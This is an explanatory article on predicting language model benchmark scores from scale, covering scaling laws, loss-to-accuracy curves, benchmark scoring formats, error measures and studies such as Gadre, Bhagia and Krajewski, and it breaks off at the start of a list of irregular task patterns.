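# Predicting language model benchmark scores from scale and from other features

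## Scaling laws, benchmarks and measures of forecast error

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train one by adjusting it to better predict a very large amount of text. They then compare it with other models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Training a large model is expensive, so developers would like to know its scores beforehand. The best-known tools for this are scaling laws, which are formulas that use a model's size and the amount of text it learns from to predict how well it will do.

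The original scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text. It is much less clear how far benchmark scores follow from model size and training data, or what else a forecaster would need to know about the model.

### Loss, perplexity and compute

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) describes the procedure common to all machine learning. One chooses a loss function that measures how bad the predictions are, tunes the parameters to make it small, and then tests the model on data not used for tuning. A network tested on the same data used to tune it could score perfectly by memorising.

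A language model's loss is the average negative log probability it gives to the actual next token. Suppose a held-out text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, and their average, 2.30, is the pretraining loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 10, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) recommends dividing the total negative log probability by the length of the text in bytes instead.

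A model that has gone through only this process is a base model, which continues the text it is given. It has not had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and this limits how it can be tested.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this estimate with a more detailed count for six models and found that the detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate. Compute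 therefore adds almost no information once N and D are known.

### Two formulas for loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power of N when data was plentiful, and as a power of D when the model was large. One equation joins the two trends:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

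The fitted exponents are about 0.076 for N and 0.095 for D, with constants of about 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters and 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens. N excludes the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. With unlimited data, each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or about 0.95.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a different form to more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

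$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. Kaplan's formula has no E term, so its predicted loss approaches zero as N and D grow, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the real curve must flatten at some point.

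The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original plots and found that the published curve did not fit them. Rounding explained much of the gap. The rest came from an optimiser that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The refit keeps the same form, with E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478 in the parameter term, and B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658 in the data term.

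For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.3572 + 0.1974 = 2.3718. Doubling the parameters while keeping the data fixed changes only the middle term, which falls to 0.2806. The loss drops 3.2% to 2.2952, and perplexity drops from 10.7 to 9.9. A second doubling lowers the loss by about 0.060, compared with 0.077 for the first. Kaplan's formula gives a loss of 2.39 for the original model and 2.28 after the first doubling, a fall of nearly 5%. The two formulas' starting values agree so well partly by luck, since the constants depend on how each group split its text into tokens.

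The two laws differ more seriously in how they divide compute between parameters and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommend 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommend raising both by the same factor. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher on a wide range of benchmarks, whereas a forecast based on parameter counts alone would have ranked Gopher higher.

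### How benchmarks produce a score

Knowing that a model's loss is 2.30 rather than 2.37 isn't enough to predict how many more exam questions it will get right, because that depends on the benchmark and on the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into a score.

A base model often fails to answer questions in a usable format, so testers tend not to have it generate answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that pretraining evaluations mostly compare the likelihoods of given answers, while checking a generated answer is standard for models after post-training. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, describe the likelihood method. The program appends one candidate answer to the question, runs the model over the whole string and adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. It repeats this for every candidate,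 and the one with the highest total counts as the model's choice.

Each HellaSwag item describes the start of a scene and offers four continuations, so the model doesn't have to write anything. In a sample item from *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024), the scene is a man on a water ski, and the endings include "struggles a little bit as he talks about it" and "is seated in a boat with three other people".

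Every extra token lowers an answer's total log probability, so raw sums favour short answers. A four-token ending with a log probability of −2 per token totals −8, so it beats a ten-token ending at −1.2 per token, which totals −12, even though each token in the longer ending is more probable. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total by the answer's length, or by subtracting the answer's log probability without the question.

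A larger choice is whether to show the model the answer options. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answer texts. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the program compares only the probabilities of the letters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) explain in *OLMES* that smaller base models need the cloze format, although it is unnatural, while larger ones can use the lettered format. Biderman and colleagues measured the difference on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions that nearly all have four options. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 50.1% with cloze prompts and 72.4% with lettered ones. Falcon-7B, an open model of the same size, fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, which is close to random guessing.

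That swing is bigger than most of the differences a forecaster is trying to predict, and it can reverse conclusions. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) trained six Norwegian models on different text collections and scored them under two reasonable setups, which differed in format, normalisation and metric, among other things. The two final rankings were largely opposite. So a forecast of "the HellaSwag score" only makes sense if every model is scored by the same fixed procedure.

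Some benchmarks do require the model to write:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school problems. In one that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The model writes out its working, and the answer counts only if it matches the correct total, 72.
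- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, has 164 hand-written Python problems. The model sees a function's name and a description of what it should do, and writes the body. Because many different programs can be correct, the scorer runs the code against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. If c of n attempts pass, pass@1 is simply c/n, averaged over the problems.
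- LAMBADA, from Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, asks for the last word of a story passage. People can guess the word after reading the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. The program can check whether each token of the right word was the model's top choice, without generating any text. Of all the benchmarks here, this is the closest to the pretraining task itself.

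Prompts also vary in how many solved examples come before the question, with none in a 0-shot prompt and five in a 5-shot prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces an early illustration from GPT-3, which gives the instruction to translate English to French, then a line pairing "sea otter" with "loutre de mer", then "cheese" with the French left blank. The examples do not change the model's parameters; they are more text for it to continue. They matter a lot for a base model, as Qian and colleagues explain, because a short prompt may leave the task unclear. A low 0-shot score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the prompt did not bring it out.

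Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, a study of 92 open base models, used twelve benchmarks and held the settings for each one constant across models:

| Benchmark | Task | Measure | Solved examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Science questions, almost all with four options | Accuracy | 25 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the right continuation of a scene | Accuracy | 10 |
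| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, four options | Accuracy | 0 and 5 |
| Winogrande | Choose which of two nouns fits a blank | Accuracy | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular falsehood | Accuracy | 0 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Exact match | 5 |
| HumanEval | Write a Python function | pass@1 | 0 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | Accuracy | 0 |
| XNLI, ANLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Brier score | 0 |
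| MathQA | Multiple-choice maths problems | Brier score | 0 |
| LogiQA2 | Multiple-choice logic problems | Brier score | 0 |

The last rows use the Brier score, which is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Accuracy gives each question a 1 or a 0, so a weak model can improve for a long time before the right answer overtakes the others and accuracy rises. To calculate the Brier score, the scorer rescales the probabilities to sum to one, subtracts each from its true value (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), squares the differences and adds them. Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect answer and 2 for full confidence in a wrong one.

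XNLI and ANLI have three options: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first option is right, a model that gives the options probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.36 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.545. A model that gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 has a score of 0.3025 + 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.555. The two scores are nearly equal, and both are better than the 0.667 for an even split. But only the first model's answer counts as correct when measuring accuracy, because the second model gives its highest probability to a wrong option.

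### Measuring how far a forecast misses

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. If the forecasts for three models are 43, 50 and 57% and the actual scores are 40, 50 and 60%, the errors are 3, 0 and 3 percentage points, and the MAE is 2. Liu and colleagues multiply Brier scores by 100 to put them on a similar scale, but errors on those scores are not percentage points of accuracy.

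R-squared compares the forecast with a baseline that predicts the average score for every model. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences between the actual scores and their average. In the example, that is 1 − 18/200, or 0.91. If the actual scores were instead 48, 50 and 52% and the forecasts missed by the same 3, 0 and 3 points, the MAE would still be 2, but R-squared would be 1 − 18/8, or −1.25. When all models score about the same on a benchmark, R-squared can be very low even if the forecasts are only slightly off.

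Much of the evidence on whether extra information helps comes from comparing two predictors. A scale-only predictor uses N and D, while an all-features predictor also uses selected facts about the model, such as its architecture or the composition of its training data. The relative error reduction is the drop in MAE divided by the MAE of the scale-only predictor. If the error falls from 2.0 points to 1.5, the relative reduction is 25%, but the absolute reduction is half a point, which on HumanEval is less than one problem out of 164. Someone choosing between two models mostly cares about the absolute reduction.

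### Three forecasts under one name

People use "scaling law" for at least three forecasts, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

Predicting pretraining loss from parameter count (N) and training data size (D) is the original kind of forecast and the best established of the three. The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas are the standard examples. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*) contrast it with forecasts of specific benchmark results, on which they find the literature much less conclusive.

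A forecast of accuracy from loss converts a measured or predicted loss into a benchmark score. A developer can first predict loss from scale and then accuracy from that loss, but the result then includes the errors of both steps.

Forecasting accuracy from scale fits the benchmark score directly to N and D, without using loss. It needs only these two numbers, which many developers publish. Liu and colleagues test this forecast with and without extra features. They never use loss as an input, so their results can't show whether those features would still help a forecaster who already knew the loss. Better training data, for instance, might both lower a model's loss and raise its scores, in which case a forecast based on loss would already include part of the benefit.

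## Forecasting accuracy from pretraining loss

A developer who wants to know a benchmark score before paying for the training run can get there by way of loss:

1. Train a set of small models of different sizes on different amounts of the same kind of text, and record each one's loss and benchmark score.
2. Fit a formula for loss as a function of N and D, usually the Chinchilla formula.
3. Fit a second formula for the benchmark score as a function of loss.
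4. Put the large model's N and D into the first formula, and put the resulting loss into the second.

Predicting loss from scale, and then accuracy from loss, has two advantages over predicting accuracy directly. Loss falls smoothly even while a small model scores no better than chance on the benchmark, so the first fit has a trend to extrapolate. The second fit can also use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Each checkpoint adds a pair of loss and accuracy values, so a few training runs can yield hundreds of data points.

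### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this procedure in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). They trained many of the models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal amount. Developers often over-train smaller models because they take less compute to run.

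To cover such models, Gadre and colleagues rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute, C, and the number of training tokens per parameter, M:

$$L(C,M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

This version assumes that parameters and data have the same exponent. Models with the same M fall on a straight line when the loss minus E is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Changing M shifts the line without changing its slope.

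For the second fit, they plotted the models' average error rate on a set of benchmarks against their loss on C4 text, and found an exponential curve:

$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

When loss is high, the exponential term is close to zero and the error rate stays near ε. As loss falls, the term grows, and the error rate drops faster and faster.

Five models of up to 411 million parameters were enough to fit the loss formula, at a total cost of 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The error formula needed a sixth model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the total to 2.7 × 10²⁰. The main target had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, and took about 20 times as much compute as all six together. The forecast of its loss was within 0.7%. The table gives the misses on benchmarks for a target of this size trained on each collection, as a percentage of the actual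 error rate:

| Benchmark | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

If a model gets 40% of HellaSwag items wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% is off by 32 percentage points, which makes it useless. The forecast of the average across tasks is still very accurate, presumably because some single-task forecasts were too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out.

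The 0.05% error shouldn't be taken as typical of the method, because it also missed by 2.94% on RefinedWeb and by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama. Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 tasks from a pool of 46 by keeping those on which a 154-million-parameter model already beat chance by 10 points. This is a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, but it excludes the hard benchmarks that developers most want to forecast.

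### Loss on the task's own answers

C4 loss measures how well a model predicts web pages. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with loss on each benchmark's correct answers. In one HellaSwag item, a woman is outside trying to bathe a dog, and in the correct ending the dog gets wet and runs away. The task loss for this item is the negative log probability per byte that the model assigns to that ending given the scene, and the wrong endings don't affect it.

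Their "ladder" has 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and each size trained at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They share the architecture and data mixture of the two target models, which belong to the open OLMo 2 family. One target has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is 3.2% of the compute for the smaller target and 1.3% for the larger.

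Task loss follows the Chinchilla form, with new coefficients for every benchmark. An S-shaped curve then converts it to accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The curve relating loss to accuracy is flat near chance, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Bhagia and colleagues fitted it to about 1,400 checkpoints. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, which keeps the fit reasonable on tasks where the small models do badly.

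The next table shows how far the forecasts were from the actual accuracy, in percentage points. All scores are 5-shot and use the cloze format, in which the prompt doesn't include the list of answer options. The forecasts in the last two columns use C4 loss instead of task loss.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, C4 loss | 13B, C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
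| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

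Scores on single tasks are sometimes predictable. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, every forecast from task loss came within about 2 points of the actual score. The forecasts for the two ARC sets were poor because the first formula overestimated their task loss.

C4 loss gave more accurate forecasts on average than task loss, which is some evidence against the idea that the loss should come from the task. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the ARC sets, while task loss was more accurate on MMLU, HellaSwag, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA for both targets. Bhagia and colleagues suspect that C4 happens to cover similar subjects to some of the benchmarks. They recommend task loss as the safer general choice, though a forecaster has to choose before knowing which loss will be more accurate.

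Before starting a large run, a developer can get some warning of which benchmarks will be hard to forecast. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Benchmarks with more variation tended to have larger errors when accuracy was predicted from loss, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B target. The same ladder also gave usable forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with over 200 times the ladder's compute, with errors under 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

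The method is hard to apply to the lettered format, in which small models score at chance. The two target models also scored at chance at first, then improved abruptly, then slowly. To forecast lettered MMLU scores, Bhagia and colleagues had to fit the second curve to checkpoints from the targets' own training, up to about halfway through for the 7B model and a quarter of the way through for the 13B model. The final forecasts were off by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but a developer would have to pay for much of the training run before getting them.

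Fitting each task separately can also give an accurate forecast of an average score. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts answer loss from compute, and accuracy from answer loss, for 17 tasks, then rescales the mean to estimate CORE, a 22-task score. For a model left out of every fit, the forecast was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865.

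Forecasts can also use information in the model's predictions beyond their average loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) runs a model over expert-written solutions and records, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. Forecasts of later accuracy that used such measures from early checkpoints had roughly half the error of forecasts from loss or compute, over an 18-fold increase in compute.

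### How a small error in loss grows

The rounded coefficients that Bhagia and colleagues published are enough to work through a forecast for HellaSwag. For the 7B target, with 6.89 billion parameters outside the embeddings and 3.95 trillion tokens, the first formula gives a task loss of:

$$L = \frac{11.23}{N^{0.20}} + \frac{60.37}{D^{0.26}} + 0.50 = 0.121 + 0.032 + 0.500 = 0.653$$

The second formula converts this to accuracy:

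$$\mathrm{Acc} = 0.99 - \frac{0.73}{1 + e^{-12.74(0.653 - 0.77)}} = 0.99 - 0.134 = 0.856$$

The forecast accuracy is 85.6%. If the true loss is 3% higher than forecast, at 0.673, the second formula gives 82.6%, so a loss error of 0.02 changes the predicted accuracy by 3 points. Doubling the number of parameters would lower the forecast loss by only 2.4%, so a 3% error in loss is like being wrong about the model's size by more than a factor of two.

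Even rounding the exponents changes the forecast. An exponent of 0.195 also rounds to 0.20, and using it for N lowers the forecast to 83.4%. The trained model scored about 82%, and Bhagia and colleagues' forecast with unrounded coefficients was within 1.2 points of that.

How much an error in predicted loss affects predicted accuracy depends on where the model is on the curve relating the two. At a loss of 0.77, the middle of the HellaSwag curve, accuracy is 62.5%, and a 3% higher loss lowers it by 5.3 points to 57.2%. The MMLU curve is less steep, and the same 3% error changes the 7B forecast by only 1.8 points.

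The second formula has errors of its own, since it would miss somewhat even with the true loss. If δ is the error in the predicted loss, the total miss is roughly:

$$\text{miss} \approx \text{slope of the curve} \times \delta + \text{miss of the second formula given the true loss}$$

The errors from the two steps can add up or cancel. For the 7B target on ARC Challenge, the relative error was 7.0% for the loss forecast and 7.6% for the accuracy predicted by the second formula alone. The full forecast was off by 16.9%. On Social IQa, the separate errors were 4.3% and 4.7%, but they were in opposite directions, so the full forecast was off by only 2.0%. An accurate forecast on one benchmark may therefore mean that both steps worked or that their errors offset each other.

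Improving one step can make the whole forecast worse. Bhagia and colleagues tried a measure that compares the right answer's probability with those of the wrong answers, since accuracy depends on both. Given the measure's true value, they could predict accuracy better than from task loss, with an average relative error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But the full forecasts were worse, missing by an average of 5.1 points for the 7B target and 5.3 for the 13B, because the measure varies so little. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in predicting the measure can cause a large error in predicted accuracy.

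In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) separately measured the error from the second step, converting loss to accuracy. They gave an S-shaped formula each model's true average loss, so any error had to come from the conversion. Its predictions were still off by 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks, including 4.0 on HellaSwag and 3.6 on MMLU. The errors were about four times as large on model families outside the fit as on new runs of the recipe used in the fit, which suggests that a curve fitted to one family doesn't transfer well to another.

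Hu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to make the forecast, which cut the average error to 1.99 points. Unlike the formula, the network used the target model's scores over the first fifth of its training and the probabilities that model gave to individual tokens. A version with only the early scores, and no loss information, was off by 0.9 points on HellaSwag and 2.1 on MMLU. For these tasks, a run's early accuracy was more useful for forecasting than its exact later loss.

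### Going straight from compute to accuracy

If the two steps compound each other's errors, one remedy is to drop the first. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. Their main formula holds the number of tokens per parameter at 20 and needs only compute:

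$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a test where guessing gets 25%, a score of 62.5% becomes a Q of 0.5. Each benchmark has its own A and α.

This formula can produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose α is set so that ten times the compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. If Q starts at 0.06, it rises to 0.25, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.84 with successive tenfold increases in compute, so the gains first grow and then shrink.

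Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecast twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times more compute. They left out runs that were within 5 points of chance. Averaged over the benchmarks, the direct and two-step forecasts missed by:

| Method | Average miss, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct, power law above | 1.5 |
| Direct, more flexible curve with a bend | 2.0 |
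| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 |

In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the power law's average error is slightly higher, at 2.0 points. The errors are 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions), 1.7 on HumanEval, 3.0 on HellaSwag and 5.6 on GSM8K. Krajewski and colleagues also give a version for varying numbers of tokens per parameter, which replaces the right-hand side with a term for N and a term for D. Its error on held-out runs was 1.8 points.

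They attribute the two-step method's poor results to compounding errors, and say that it often fits the small models better but then fails to extrapolate. Their own averages don't support the claim of a better fit. On the data used for fitting, the typical error was 1.7 to 2.3 points for the two-step formulas and 1.1 for the direct power law. Part of the two-step method's disadvantage therefore existed before any extrapolation, and the comparison doesn't show how much compounding added.

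Bhagia and colleagues tried a direct fit a year earlier and got the opposite result. They merged their two formulas into one with seven free coefficients and fitted it to the final scores of their 16 ladder models, but its predictions were off by more than 30 points on average. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula did not depend on model size.

Differences between the studies could explain why these results seem to conflict. Two coefficients are much easier to estimate than seven, and Krajewski and colleagues had many more runs to fit them to. They also extrapolated much less far, to targets with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit, while the OLMo 2 targets had about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. It seems reasonable to prefer the direct formula for a modest increase in compute at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, but nobody has shown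 that it would still be more accurate over the longer distance.

### Fits made on small models

The small models used to forecast a larger model's accuracy need to be larger than those used to forecast its loss. When Gadre and colleagues dropped their 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second fit, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. On MMLU, Bhagia and colleagues had a relative error of 1.3% for the 7B target with their full ladder of small models, but about 12% with small models that together used only 0.1% of the target's compute. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the existing ones for longer.

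Delphi, a set of open models that the Marin project trained to study scaling, shows most clearly how much harder it can be to forecast accuracy than loss. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than that model took, and came within 0.2%. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the two-step method to forecast the same model's GSM8K score, which is 25.9%, from the smaller Delphi models alone. They got an almost flat line at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solve at most 2% of the problems, so the second formula has no rise in accuracy to fit.

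One way around this is to fit the second formula to stronger models from other developers. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried this and got a good fit. But the largest Delphi model is near the steepest part of the curve, so small errors in predicted loss again became large errors in predicted accuracy. A developer training the strongest model yet also can't use this approach, because there are no stronger models to fit the formula to.

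Their own solution is to make the benchmark easier in a controlled way. They show a small model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token, and then fit one S-shaped curve to accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary benchmark. When the help came from a stronger model, runs of up to 10²⁰ operations forecast the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model to within 3 points, even though that model used a thousand times more compute. A curve fitted to the small models' scores without help missed by 13 points.

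Even this method needs repeated runs, because training the same small model with a different random seed gives a somewhat different score. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged scores over three seeds at every size below the largest. Their forecasts then missed by 3.3 points on average, compared with 10.2 when they used only the original Delphi runs, most of which had a single seed.

Small models are also harder to train well, and this can hide a scaling law even in loss. A badly chosen hyperparameter, a training setting such as how large each adjustment to the parameters should be, raises a model's loss above what its size and data would allow. The fit then wrongly includes that increase in the effect of size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted loss formulas to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. The law was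 not visible with 4 combinations of settings per size, was still too noisy to estimate with 16, became clear with 64, and was accurate only with 256.

This is because good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. However, if data grows in step with parameters, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, so many university groups can afford the search Lourie and colleagues recommend.

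Very long extrapolations are unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the loss formula several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, where the forecast depends mostly on E, the loss that remains at infinite scale. E can't be measured from small models because they are too far from that limit. Converting loss to accuracy would widen the spread further.

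For this reason, Lourie and colleagues mainly use small models to compare the loss of different designs, such as two ways of arranging a transformer's layers. They don't try to forecast benchmark scores, and they cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They also compare only designs trained on the same data, because with different data a lower loss no longer guarantees a more capable model.

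## Why equal loss can mean unequal accuracy

A curve that converts loss to accuracy gives the same score to every model with the same loss, but actual models scatter around such curves. On multiple-choice tests, one reason is that the loss on a right answer depends only on that answer's probability, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

### From log probability to accuracy

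Consider two invented models and a question with four possible answers. Each model gives some probability to the full text of every answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the first wrong answer | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Probability of the second wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the third wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the right answer | 2.81 | 2.81 |
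| Right answer's share of the total | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

Both models have the same loss on the right answer, −log 0.06, or 2.81. To score the models, the program divides each answer's probability by the total for all four, which is 0.12 for model A and 0.20 for model B. It counts the answer with the largest share as the model's choice. For model B, that is the first wrong answer, with a share of 0.45.

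More training can lower a model's loss on the right answer and still make the model switch to a wrong one. If model A's probability for the right answer rose to 0.08 and its probability for the first wrong answer rose to 0.10, its loss would fall to 2.53, but it would now choose the wrong answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link between scores and compute, using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between scores and training compute within each family, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer, but only 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability of all the answer choices. Brier scores correlated with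 compute about as weakly as these shares did, and accuracy correlated more weakly still. The other benchmarks had similar patterns.

Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which is smoother, doesn't avoid the problem. The Brier score is calculated from each answer choice's share of the probability, and those shares already depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers.

Part of the drop at the final step, from shares to accuracy, occurs because ties lower the rank correlation. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, accuracy never falls as compute rises, but its rank correlation with compute is only 0.58 because the other seven models are tied. Ties can't explain the larger drop, from 90% to 40%, which happens before the scores become zeros and ones.

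These effects also don't have to cancel out over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on each of 100 four-option questions. If the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, the model gets all 100 questions right. If a single wrong answer has the whole 0.6, it gets none right. The wrong answers total 0.6 in both cases, so a forecaster would need to know how the model divides that total among them on each question.

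Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows. But among questions with the same probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong answers can differ by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer of every question, and leave open whether those trends would extrapolate.

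Their study covers only multiple-choice tests, and it measures correlations but makes no forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU and HellaSwag scores to within about 2 points while ignoring the wrong answers. So within a single training recipe, the probabilities of wrong answers can evidently change predictably enough for a forecast to work.

### Tasks that don't follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the results of Gadre and colleagues and examined how accuracy changed with loss on all 46 of their tasks. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved predictably, meaning that accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

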